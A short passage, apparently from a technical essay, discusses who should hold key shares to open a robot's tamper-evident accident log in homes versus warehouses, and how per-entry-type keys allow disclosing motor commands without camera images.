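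Requiring two of the three shares to open the log seems a sensible default for a robot in someone's home. After an accident, the authority and the family could open the log even if the manufacturer refused or had gone out of business.

It works less well in a warehouse, where the owner is the employer. The employer and the manufacturer may both be liable, and together they could stop the authority from opening the log. If an independent inspection body held a fourth share, the authority could open the log without either of them. The manufacturer and employer could still read the log together, but without the signing key they couldn't change it unnoticed.

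Whoever holds the keys to a log should be able to disclose some entries without disclosing them all. Schneier and Kelsey derive each entry's reading key partly from the type of entry, so an investigator could receive the keys for motor commands but not for camera images. The Agent Flight Recorder can release the key for a single entry, but if a court orders the operator to hand over a batch key, the investigator can read all 100 entries in that batch. For a robot that works in people's homes, keeping images under separate keys from the start would be safer.
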